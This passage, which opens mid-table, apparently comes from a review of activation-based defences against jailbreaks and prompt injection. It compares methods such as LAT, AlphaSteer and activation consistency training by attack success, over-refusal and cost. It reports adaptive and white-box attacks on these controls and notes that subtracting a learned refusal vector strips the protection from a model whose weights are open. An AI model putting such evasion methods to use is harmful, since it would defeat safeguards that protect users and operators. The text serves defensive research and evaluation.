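| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 49% | 5.4 / 83% | 5.7 / 36% |
| LAT | 5.1 / 38% | 6.7 / 32% | 5.8 / 28% |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 / 24% | 5.9 / 26% | 4.5 / 26% |
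| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0 / 17% | 5.3 / 21% | 4.5 / 23% |

The comparison with AlphaSteer on Mistral is the most informative. AlphaSteer scored 5.9 after training on examples of all six jailbreak families, but about 30 on families left out of its training. The new control scored 5.3 without training on any real jailbreaks. This is good evidence that simulation can replace a collection of known attacks, at least for these six families. The paper describes its attack success rates as mostly below 5%, but the figures are StrongREJECT scores, and only 10 of the 18 are below 5.

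Over-refusal was lower than with the other controls but still much higher than with no control. The measured rate may be too low, because the training data included 500 borderline questions from OR-Bench. The researchers also chose the number of steps using HarmBench attacks and OR-Bench questions, and they used the same two benchmarks for the final results.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the simulation. On Mistral, a simpler version with a single linear step scored only 0.5–1.4 points worse on each of five attacks, and its over-refusal was 3 points higher.

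The adaptive test used white-box attacks that optimised a suffix against the protected Mistral model. The score was 63.3 without protection. With protection, it was 7.1 under the ordinary suffix attack, 12.6 under the adaptive attack, and 15.5 when the adaptive attack also targeted the control's weak spots. The control therefore kept most of its effect, but its developers ran the test themselves, using one attack method on one model. *Steering Beyond the Support* also warns that simulated disturbances may not reach the activations produced by ciphers and other encodings, which were the attacks AlphaSteer was weakest against on Llama.

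### Activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues train on real attacks and have no inner search for the worst disturbance. Each training pair contains a clean prompt and an attacked version of it. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses. Activation consistency training minimises

Σ ‖h_new(attacked) − h_old(clean)‖²

over every layer and the last few tokens of the prompt, where h_old comes from the original model and h_new from the model in training. These tokens, typically about six, mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, so they are the same in both prompts. The training teaches the model to represent a disguised request as it already represents the plain one. Circuit breakers, by contrast, push harmful representations away from their original position.

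Output consistency training uses the same pairs but trains the model to answer the attacked prompt as the original model answered the clean one. Shah and colleagues compared the two methods on five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For jailbreaks, they trained each model on about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. The fixed test used 98 new requests with ready-made jailbreaks. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacking model against each protected model. The attacking model received the replies and their scores, and had 40 attempts at each of 100 requests.

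| Model | Fixed: none | Fixed: activation | Fixed: output | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: activation | Adaptive: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 5% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 2% | 51% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74% | 11% | 14% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

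These are among the best results against an adaptive attacker for any control that works on activations. The attacker succeeded on almost every request when the models were unprotected. After activation training, it failed on every request for two of the models. But it started from examples of the same kind of automated rewriting that had supplied the training pairs, so the test shows resistance to a persistent attacker who uses a familiar style. Shah and colleagues did not test long conversations or white-box attacks.

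Activation training may have an advantage on reasoning models because it acts just before the reasoning begins. When Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with arguments for complying, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks, while most of the output-trained models complied.

The training also produced something close to a refusal vector. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues averaged the change in activations caused by training and used it to steer the original model. At high strength, the model refused every jailbreak, along with 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the same vector from the trained model removed nearly all of its protection. The effect was only partial on three of the other models, but anyone with the Qwen model's weights could undo the defence this way.

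### Why prompt-injection tests also score the user's task

Training worked much less well against prompt injections, which are planted instructions that a model should ignore. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections in one benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time after activation training, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59% of 108 examples. If every attempt on every example had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 11%, so the repeated attempts explain much of the gap but not all. On Gemma 4, the attacker succeeded on at least 96% of examples under either kind of training.

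A model could resist every injection by refusing to do anything, so Shah and colleagues also measured how often it completed the user's task while ignoring the injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, activation training led to a lower adaptive ASR than output training, but the model completed the task and ignored the injection on only 40% of examples, compared with 69% after output training. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training led to a slightly lower ASR, but the model did both about twice as often after activation training (47% against 22%).

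Both measures count an example if any of its eight attempts qualifies, so the same example can count as both a successful attack and a completed task. Users who send each request only once would see fewer completed tasks than these figures suggest.

### What the protection costs

The over-refusal and ability figures for LAT below come from the tests in *Steering Beyond the Support*. The ability tests differ between methods, so only large differences in that column mean much.

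| Method | Training | Borderline questions refused | Largest loss of ability | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 9 times the computation of refusal training | 28–38%, up from 2–7% | 5 points | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 64 disturbances at once, with about 64 times the activation memory | 4–20%, up from 1–10% | 3 points | None |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | A small extra network; the model stays unchanged | 17–23%, up from 2–7% | 4 points | 0.08 seconds per prompt |
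| Activation consistency training | About 100 attacked prompts and 100 harmless ones per model | Not measured | 8 points | None |

All four need little computation to train compared with methods that search for real attack prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that an earlier search-based method needed more than 700 times as much computation as LAT. Chen and colleagues' method produces a simulated attack in 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.85 seconds for LAT.

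Over-refusal is the larger drawback, and it depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. A paper by Chen and colleagues shares several authors with *Steering Beyond the Support*, yet the two papers disagree about how often Mistral refuses borderline questions after LAT. One reports 5% and the other 32%. Activation consistency training lowered general knowledge scores by 3–8 points, compared with 0–2 for output training, but nobody has published its effect on borderline questions.

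### Internal signals alongside other safeguards

A hosted service can also filter prompts, check answers and watch for users who keep trying, so none of these methods has to stop every attack. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and an activation control misses 20%. Only 2% of attacks pass both if the misses are unrelated, but 10% do if every attack that fools the filter also fools the control.

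Combining safeguards therefore helps more when they rely on different information. JBShield's steering, which uses the same two directions as its gate, stopped fewer than half of the attacks that got past the gate. A defense that rewrites answers to mislead automated attackers stopped most of the attacks that got past circuit breakers. A check for consistency across layers, such as RTV, could add another source of information because it blocks unusual prompts that steering might fail to correct.

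Text filters also miss attacks. Shah and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B filter for prompt injections, and it flagged only 21–32% of them. They leave open whether activation training and output training would strengthen or interfere with each other. Li and colleagues gave their human testers models without any filters, so a service that included filters might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

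An internal signal can also trigger a second check instead of a refusal. A false alarm then does little harm, because it leads to another check rather than denying a harmless user an answer. The signal can be useful even if it is not reliable enough to block prompts by itself.
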